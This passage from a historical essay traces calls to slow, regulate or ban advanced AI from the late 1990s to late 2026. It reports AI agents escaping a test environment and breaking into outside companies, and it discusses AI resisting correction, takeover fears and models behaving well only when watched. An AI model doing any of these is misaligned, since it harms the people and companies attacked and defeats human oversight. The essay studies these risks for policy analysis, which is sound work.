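The distinction gave differential technological development a clearer political basis. A few people can speed up a useful technology, but slowing a dangerous one usually requires a majority, and giving it up requires everyone's cooperation. Yudkowsky therefore advised people to ask which technologies they could realistically speed up or slow down, and in what order they wanted them to arrive.

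He also described two conditions under which law could help. If the first powerful AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself, and if many friendly AIs could protect people from a few unfriendly ones, it would be enough for most developers to behave well. Governments could then require researchers to report their safety plans and penalise those whose machines did damage. He had been less open to regulation in 2001, when he had not wanted Congress to enact even his own recommendations. But he doubted that the conditions would hold. If the first superintelligence could quickly become too powerful to oppose, a few people had to learn how to make one friendly before anyone built an unfriendly one.

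One reckless rival could ruin this plan, just as it could ruin a ban. The small group can act without its rivals' consent, but it must finish before they do. Money was another difficulty. Yudkowsky wrote that raising a hundred million dollars was vastly easier than changing global politics. In February 2006 SIAI had received a thousandth of that sum, $100,000, from the investor Peter Thiel, a gift its staff regarded as a turning point.

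In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated online whether an AI could rapidly improve its own abilities. Hanson, who had questioned Vinge's claims about speed ten years earlier, expected more gradual progress. Although the disagreement was about economics and computer science, it affected which political strategies could work. Gradual progress would give voters and legislators time to respond to early accidents, so a strategy that needed a majority might work. Their response would probably come too late if AI improved as rapidly as Yudkowsky expected.

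### Astronomers, judges and AI researchers

People outside the transhumanist movement were also writing about global disasters. Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, argued in *Our Final Century* (2003) that civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving until 2100. This was gloomier than Bostrom's minimum of 25 per cent, although civilisation could collapse without the disaster being permanent. Rees did not share the excitement about superintelligence. Burden and colleagues report that he placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to the Christian expectation of the Rapture. They consider his scepticism reasonable because neither formal theory nor observations supported the early arguments.

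Richard Posner, an American federal judge, took AI more seriously. In *Catastrophe* (2004), he applied cost-benefit analysis to very unlikely but very large disasters. His discussion of AI was apparently independent of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, according to a later post on MIRI's blog quoted in the *Timeline of AI safety*. Posner feared that machines might become self-aware, reconsider their goals and decide not to be "bossed around by a dumber species". This is nearly the opposite of the paperclip problem, in which the machine never reconsiders its goals. Permanently fixing an AI's goals would prevent the disaster Posner feared, but it would guarantee the one Bostrom described if those goals were wrong.

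In 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, giving the study of existential risk a place at a leading university. As late as 2012, the institute and SIAI were the only two major research organisations in the world that focused largely on such risks.

The AI profession's first considered response came soon after Yudkowsky's chapter. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel of AI researchers to study the long-term future of their field. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the site of the biologists' 1975 meeting. Unlike the biologists, the panel's members had not paused any research before they met, and they did not recommend a pause.

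In a summary published that August, the panel said it was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. It suggested explaining to the public why scientists considered these outcomes unlikely. But members also thought it worthwhile to develop better ways to understand and check the behaviour of complex programs, to reduce surprises.

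The panel's members knew far more about existing AI than most of the people who had warned about superintelligence. Their scepticism was good evidence that no known program was close to taking over, but weaker evidence about machines decades away. The summary gave no probability, so readers could not tell whether "unlikely" meant one chance in ten or one in a million. Bostrom would have called for more research in the first case and perhaps not in the second. He and the panel could still agree that somebody should study how to keep advanced programs under control. They would have found it harder to agree on whether to ban them.

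### Probability and democratic control

Burden and colleagues describe the 2000s as a shift from speculative futurism to more rigorous reasoning based on decision theory and probability theory. That description fits the work on machine goals. By 2008 writers could explain precisely why a machine might resist correction, but the dates and percentages they gave were still largely guesses.

Under the new approach, partial remedies had some value. Joy's critics had often dismissed relinquishment because it could not be complete. Bostrom proposed a rule, *Maxipok*, that people should maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. By that rule, a safety method that cut the risk from 20 to 15 per cent would be well worth having. In principle, so would an imperfect law or moratorium, provided that it lowered the total risk. Bostrom and Yudkowsky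 rarely made that calculation for AI, because they assumed that a failure to stop everyone would leave the most careless people ahead in developing it.

It also gave great influence to whoever supplied the estimates. As the nanotechnology calculation shows, a change of a few percentage points can reverse the advice to hurry or wait, and ordinary voters had no way to check the numbers. Bostrom wanted a better-informed public and a "constructive political debate", but in his discussion of pre-emptive force, public support mattered mainly because democracies would find it hard to act decisively without it.

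He argued in his 2003 paper that every human being, and probably many animals, should receive a significant share of the benefits of superintelligence, and he warned against builders who would make the machine serve only themselves. But he gave the public no part in deciding whether to take the risk or in choosing the machine's goals. Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal would have included everyone's wishes, as calculated by a machine, but without a vote. Hibbard wanted the public to choose through elections and law.

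Yudkowsky had already told Hibbard that it was pointless to argue about an AI's values until somebody knew how to instil them. That is true once someone has decided to build the machine, but it does not explain why the people who hope to build it should make that decision for everyone else.

Regulation had returned to the discussion by 2015, when Sotala and Yampolskiy reviewed proposed responses to the danger of advanced AI and included regulation among the most promising for the medium term. Sotala worked at MIRI, formerly SIAI.

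## What the early calls shared, and how later calls compare

The early cases differ in what people feared, what they asked for and whom they expected to enforce it.

| Who spoke | Feared event | Measure asked for | Enforcer | Main objection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kevin Warwick, 1997 | Intelligent networks dominate people | Anti-proliferation treaty | Not stated | Most AI researchers did not share his forecasts | No treaty; he turned to implants |
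| Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1998 | War or grey goo comes before superintelligence | Superintelligence as soon as possible | Nobody | A machine can understand morality and ignore it | He later called his premise a mistake |
| Nick Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence with bad values | Good values, perhaps a short delay | The machine's makers | Errors in the chosen values could be disastrous | No method for instilling values |
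| den Otter, 1999 | A reckless seed AI | Delay, then close monitoring of research | Not stated | Rivals and secret projects would continue | No action |
| Bill Joy, 2000 | Self-copying technology causes mass destruction | Relinquishment of certain research | Inspectors and a scientists' code | Nobody could enforce it, and people would lose the benefits | Wide debate, no halt |
| Foresight Institute, 2000 | Abuse or escape of self-copying machines | Guidelines for developers | Insurers and suppliers, later governments | Malicious developers would ignore them | No known adopters |
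| Hugo de Garis, 2001 | War over building artilects | A public warning, so that people could choose a ban | The public | Nobody could know the outcome | No known policy |
| SIAI, 2001 | AI with mistaken goals that nobody can correct | Guidelines on Friendly AI | Informal pressure from experts | Owners would choose the goals | No known adopters outside SIAI |
| Stephen Hawking, 2001 | Computers take over | Connections between brains and computers | Nobody | Strong AI need not be avoided | Wide but often inaccurate press coverage |
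| Brad Sherman, 2003 | A competitor to humanity | Study, with 5 per cent of nanotechnology research money | Federal agencies | Outsiders would interfere with research | A clause in the 2003 law, no reserved money |
| Bill Hibbard, 2003 | AI that serves only its owners | A law on the values of powerful learning machines | Government inspectors | The required design could itself be fatal | No law |

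No government responded to any of these people by halting AI research or imposing a binding rule on AI developers. Only Warwick, Joy and Hibbard clearly wanted restrictions that would have needed government backing, and by 2003 Joy preferred to let scientists police themselves. Nobody in the table proposed a moratorium with a fixed length or a condition for ending it, and Bostrom discussed a one-year wait only as a hypothetical.

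Most critics agreed that the danger was at least partly real but attacked the proposed remedy. British AI researchers, however, rejected Warwick's forecasts and ignored his proposed treaty. Some of Joy's critics also doubted that intelligent machines were coming.

Sherman, who asked only for research, got furthest with Congress. Foresight and SIAI also asked for little, only voluntary rules, but apparently persuaded no outside developer to adopt them.

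### Five explanations for the early failures

One explanation is that AI was too weak to alarm people. The House hearing of 2003 supports this. The three witnesses who gave dates put superhuman intelligence 25 to 45 years away, and the committee had a more immediate concern in sunscreen particles. Joy's essay counts against it, because he alarmed a large audience while admitting that machines could not yet think. Self-copying nanomachines did not exist either, but Congress still ordered a study of them. A distant technology could therefore attract attention and research, but deciding what to forbid was much harder.

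Linking AI with nanotechnology may also have hurt the early calls, because officials lost sight of AI once nanotechnology came to mean small particles. But Hibbard's draft law, from the same spring, dealt only with AI and did no better. The link may even have helped Sherman, who would otherwise have had no bill in which to raise AI.

Joy's essay best supports the view that vague demands hurt the early calls. He never listed the research he wanted to stop, so critics could accuse him of opposing almost anything. Hibbard gave a numerical threshold and an enforcement plan, but far fewer people noticed his proposal. The ETC Group's call to halt commercial production of new nanomaterials was also clear, and British experts later recommended a partial moratorium. But clarity was not the call's only advantage, because ETC was an experienced campaign organisation and the materials were already on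 sale.

Christine Peterson of Foresight told Congress that other countries would carry on during a moratorium. Fear of rivals is a reason to refuse a moratorium, but it cannot easily explain why the committee refused to reserve five per cent of research money for social and ethical questions, since doing so would barely have slowed American laboratories.

The last explanation is that the people most convinced of the danger wanted the technology or distrusted government. Yudkowsky fits it well, because in 2001 he feared a badly designed AI but opposed regulating it. But Hibbard also feared AI, and he wanted the government to control it. Yudkowsky had no power to block the law Hibbard proposed, and there is no sign that Congress considered it. Enthusiasts did have some influence in Washington, where two of the four witnesses in 2003, Kurzweil and Peterson, favoured the technology and argued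 against broad restrictions.

### The pause letter and Yudkowsky's ban

Since 2023 people have made new calls for restraint under very different conditions. AI has become powerful, the argument that it might be dangerous no longer depends on nanotechnology, and some of the warnings come from the people who build it.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey, 2023) reports that the signers wanted governments to "institute a moratorium" if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily. The signers included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Unlike anyone in the table, they specified both what should stop and a minimum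 length of time.

Bailey opposed the pause. The signers wanted developers to be confident that powerful AI would have good effects before building it, which he thought required nearly perfect foresight. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, preferred to release less powerful systems and learn from them. Robin Hanson, who had organised the 1998 debate about the singularity, argued that it was too early to design controls for failures nobody had seen. Learning from early systems works only if their failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to later failures to be informative.

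The laboratories did not pause. Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. In *Time* magazine that month, he called for a complete shutdown and was willing to have governments destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike. He had once planned for SIAI to build friendly AI first, but that plan gave him no reason to leave large companies alone once they were building AI without knowing how to make it friendly.

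In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for an international ban on building superintelligence. They suggested that nobody should own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. If the chips are Nvidia H100s, the limit is about eight times the speed threshold that Hibbard guessed in 2003. That year Yudkowsky had challenged supporters of regulation to name one enforceable rule. The rule in his book, like part of Hibbard's, relies on counting chips. But Yudkowsky wanted to stop developers from building superintelligence, while Hibbard wanted to tell them what it should value.

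### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped a test environment. The agents had broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt.

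A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that they wanted the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes their request for an international effort on "technical and governance tools". OpenAI itself endorsed the idea in a statement that the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

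Axios compared the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing no matter what the other does, even though both would do better by cooperating. A company that slows down alone loses customers and influence to its rivals. If every company slows down together, none loses its place, but each still has a reason to cheat.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked in June for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the attack on Hugging Face could be a preview of something much worse. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a lasting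 network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, so his proposal was neither a moratorium nor relinquishment.

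He thought the 2023 pause made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. The models of that year were too weak to show serious deception or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their dangers to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that by 2026 researchers had much better systems to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

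Amodei's argument is reasonable for laboratory research, but it leaves out other uses of a pause. In 2023 governments could have spent six months writing laws, training inspectors or negotiating with other countries, none of which required a more dangerous model. Amodei himself wrote in 2026 that society needed time for public deliberation. His argument also implies that a useful slowdown must come after models become informative and before they become uncontrollable. Joy had seen the same problem of timing in the history of the atomic bomb.

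### Washington's response

Altman agreed that AI companies needed to pace frontier development, but President Donald Trump did not. Trump presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). His main reason for rejecting a slowdown was competition with China, according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Some of his allies also dismissed the companies' warnings as exaggerated or self-serving. Some House Democrats wanted to delay the autumn recess until Congress passed safeguards, but CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* found that Congress was making little progress.

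On 23 September Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced it in the House the next day. Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported the Senate introduction. The bill combines three measures that people often confused in 2000:

- **A moratorium.** Developers would have to stop training, modifying and fine-tuning advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules.
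- **Regulation.** After that, companies would need the department's permission to develop advanced models and its approval to release them.
- **A permanent ban on superintelligence.** The ban would also cover AI able to destroy humanity or take away its control.

The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that "advanced" generally means trained with at least 10^25 operations, the threshold also used in the European Union's AI Act. The department could change this threshold every year. Some offenders could face 20 years in prison. These terms are far more exact than Joy's, but the permanent ban would still be hard to apply. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* pointed out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities had gone too far.

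The administration chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duty. It still went further than Foresight's guidelines because leading developers signed it.

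### Changes since October 2026

The politics changed in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that they had won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Sanders intends to revive his bill in January.

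Trump had promised before the election to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost, according to Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If everyone voted and every Democrat voted to override, supporters would still need up to

290 − 259 = 31 Republicans in the House and 67 − 56 = 11 in the Senate.

Giella described AI as one of the few subjects with support in both parties, so this is possible, but people who support some regulation may not support a ban.

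Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. He still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but he now proposed a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, the law would require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and safety thresholds that companies must meet before continuing. The government could block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

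Anthropic adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Over those six generations, the waits would add at most

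6 × 14 = 84 days,

compared with the "extra year or two" Amodei had hoped for in September. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days, or roughly a year to a year and a half. Both figures are upper limits, because a company could continue its research with older models during the wait.

Other critics doubted Anthropic's sincerity. Charlie Bullock of the policy organisation LawAI praised the essay but said the company had supported only one federal bill, an industry draft that would have weakened state laws and limited the government's power to block models. Casar repeated his call for a ban. Amodei said he intended to make passing his proposals a top priority, so Anthropic's lobbying in the new Congress should be better evidence of its sincerity than either essay.

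On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the accord. Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), a report from a Russian state outlet, quoted a White House statement in which the companies promised minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027 and external auditors by the end of December. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech report, gave 31 January as the date for the first meeting of an independent oversight committee. The day after the 3 December meeting, the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary. Congress had not passed a pause or a ban.

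### Amodei's evaluators and Hibbard's inspectors

Amodei's embedded evaluators resemble the government inspectors Hibbard wanted to place inside private design teams. Both would see how developers train a machine instead of testing only the finished product. But Anthropic lets its evaluators in voluntarily, and they check whether the company keeps its own safety promises and report incidents. Companies could not have turned away Hibbard's inspectors, who would have applied a rule the companies had not written. Amodei compared his evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

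The first evaluators came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reported that six METR researchers had worked with nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees since mid-October. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi wrote that AI companies were letting evaluators in but withholding some of what employees could see, partly to protect intellectual property. Joy had expected companies to resist inspection for the same reason.

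The White House accord is also weaker than Hibbard's plan. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides for outside auditors but not for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. A company could choose an easy test without breaking the agreement. Amodei's proposed law is closer to Hibbard's plan because it would let the government block a model. The Sanders and Casar bill is closer still. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the bill would require companies to get authorisation before development and undergo an inspection before release.

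None of these plans fully resolves Yudkowsky's 2003 objection that a dangerous machine might behave well for as long as inspectors were watching. In a related point about Amodei's second essay, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably determine a model's future dangers, so official approval might only make risky work look safe.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators could check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company followed the practices it claimed to follow. Checking this requires records and access, but not a complete theory of machine intelligence. It would expose a broken promise, but it could not show that keeping the promise was enough to make the machine safe.

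### Which explanations survive

The weakness of AI probably explains much of the indifference before 2003, but it can't explain why no halt followed in 2026. By then AI agents had attacked real companies, and the heads of leading laboratories wanted to slow down. Stronger AI brought more political support and some binding rules, but lawmakers have been much more willing to regulate AI development than to stop it. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and California's SB 53 requires leading developers to publish safety frameworks.

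The link with nanotechnology explains the narrow wording of the 2003 law but little else, because later calls for a halt failed without that link. AI is now linked with data centres instead. Trump attacked the opponents of AI and data centres together, and the exit poll combined the two. Some voters may care more about electricity prices or noisy buildings than about superintelligence, so the poll does not show how many want a ban.

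Joy's demands were vague, which explains part of the response to him, but the 2023 letter specified a model and a minimum period, and the laboratories still did not pause. The Sanders and Casar bill is more detailed, and it had not left committee by December. Precise demands are easier to debate and enforce, but nothing in these cases suggests that precision alone wins support.

Rivalry has become a more convincing explanation. Companies fear losing to one another, while Trump and Amodei both fear that China or another authoritarian state might move ahead. A national law could address the first fear by binding every American company at once. It would not bind China, so addressing the second requires an international agreement or an American lead large enough to allow a delay. But rivalry does not explain why the administration rejected even mandatory licensing of new models, unless officials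 thought licensing would slow companies dangerously. Europe's binding rules show that governments sometimes regulate AI even when their rivals do not.

The desire for the technology is also still a useful explanation. Amodei wanted powerful AI for its benefits, and Trump wanted it for national power. Unlike Yudkowsky in 2001, Amodei could slow Anthropic himself and Trump could veto a law. Distrust of government has become a less useful explanation, because Amodei and the 1,200 employees asked the government for help, and Yudkowsky, who once opposed AI laws, wanted an international ban.

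Amodei gave three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states might get ahead, AI had great benefits, and he thought developers could build it safely. Thezvi wanted him to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined. If Amodei answered yes, he would be opposing a pause because of rivalry and doubts about enforcement. If he answered no, an agreement with China would not be enough to change his mind. Asking Trump the same question would help distinguish between the two remaining explanations.

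### The limits of the comparison

Eleven early cases cannot settle the matter. Five explanations that can each be present or absent give 32 possible combinations, nearly three times the number of cases. The cases are also not independent. Yudkowsky appears in several as a speaker or a critic, and most of the other people involved read or answered people on the same few mailing lists.

None of the early calls produced a halt or a binding AI rule, so the period offers no successful AI case for comparison. The biologists' moratorium of 1974 succeeded, but it was voluntary, short and limited to certain experiments that a small profession already knew how to perform. It differed from the AI calls in too many ways to say which difference mattered most. People's stated reasons may also differ from their real ones. A politician who wants AI for its profits can say he fears China, and a company that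 warns about AI may hope that regulation will hurt its competitors.

The surviving records also distort the picture. The Extropians and SL4 lists kept public archives, so historians can read messages Yudkowsky wrote in 1998. Few conversations in university laboratories, companies or government offices left a comparable record. The most worried people may therefore seem to have also wanted superintelligence partly because of who wrote online, since a researcher who quietly feared AI and avoided the field would have left little trace.

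No survey of AI researchers' views on superintelligence or its regulation is known from 1998 to 2003. The closest substitute is the rating of zero that experts at the Humanoids 2000 conference gave to robots displacing people. In an informal poll at a Dartmouth College conference in 2006, 41 per cent of respondents said it would take more than fifty years for machines to be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen. Both results suggest that the worried minority on the mailing lists was unrepresentative, but neither group was asked what governments should do if the majority was wrong.
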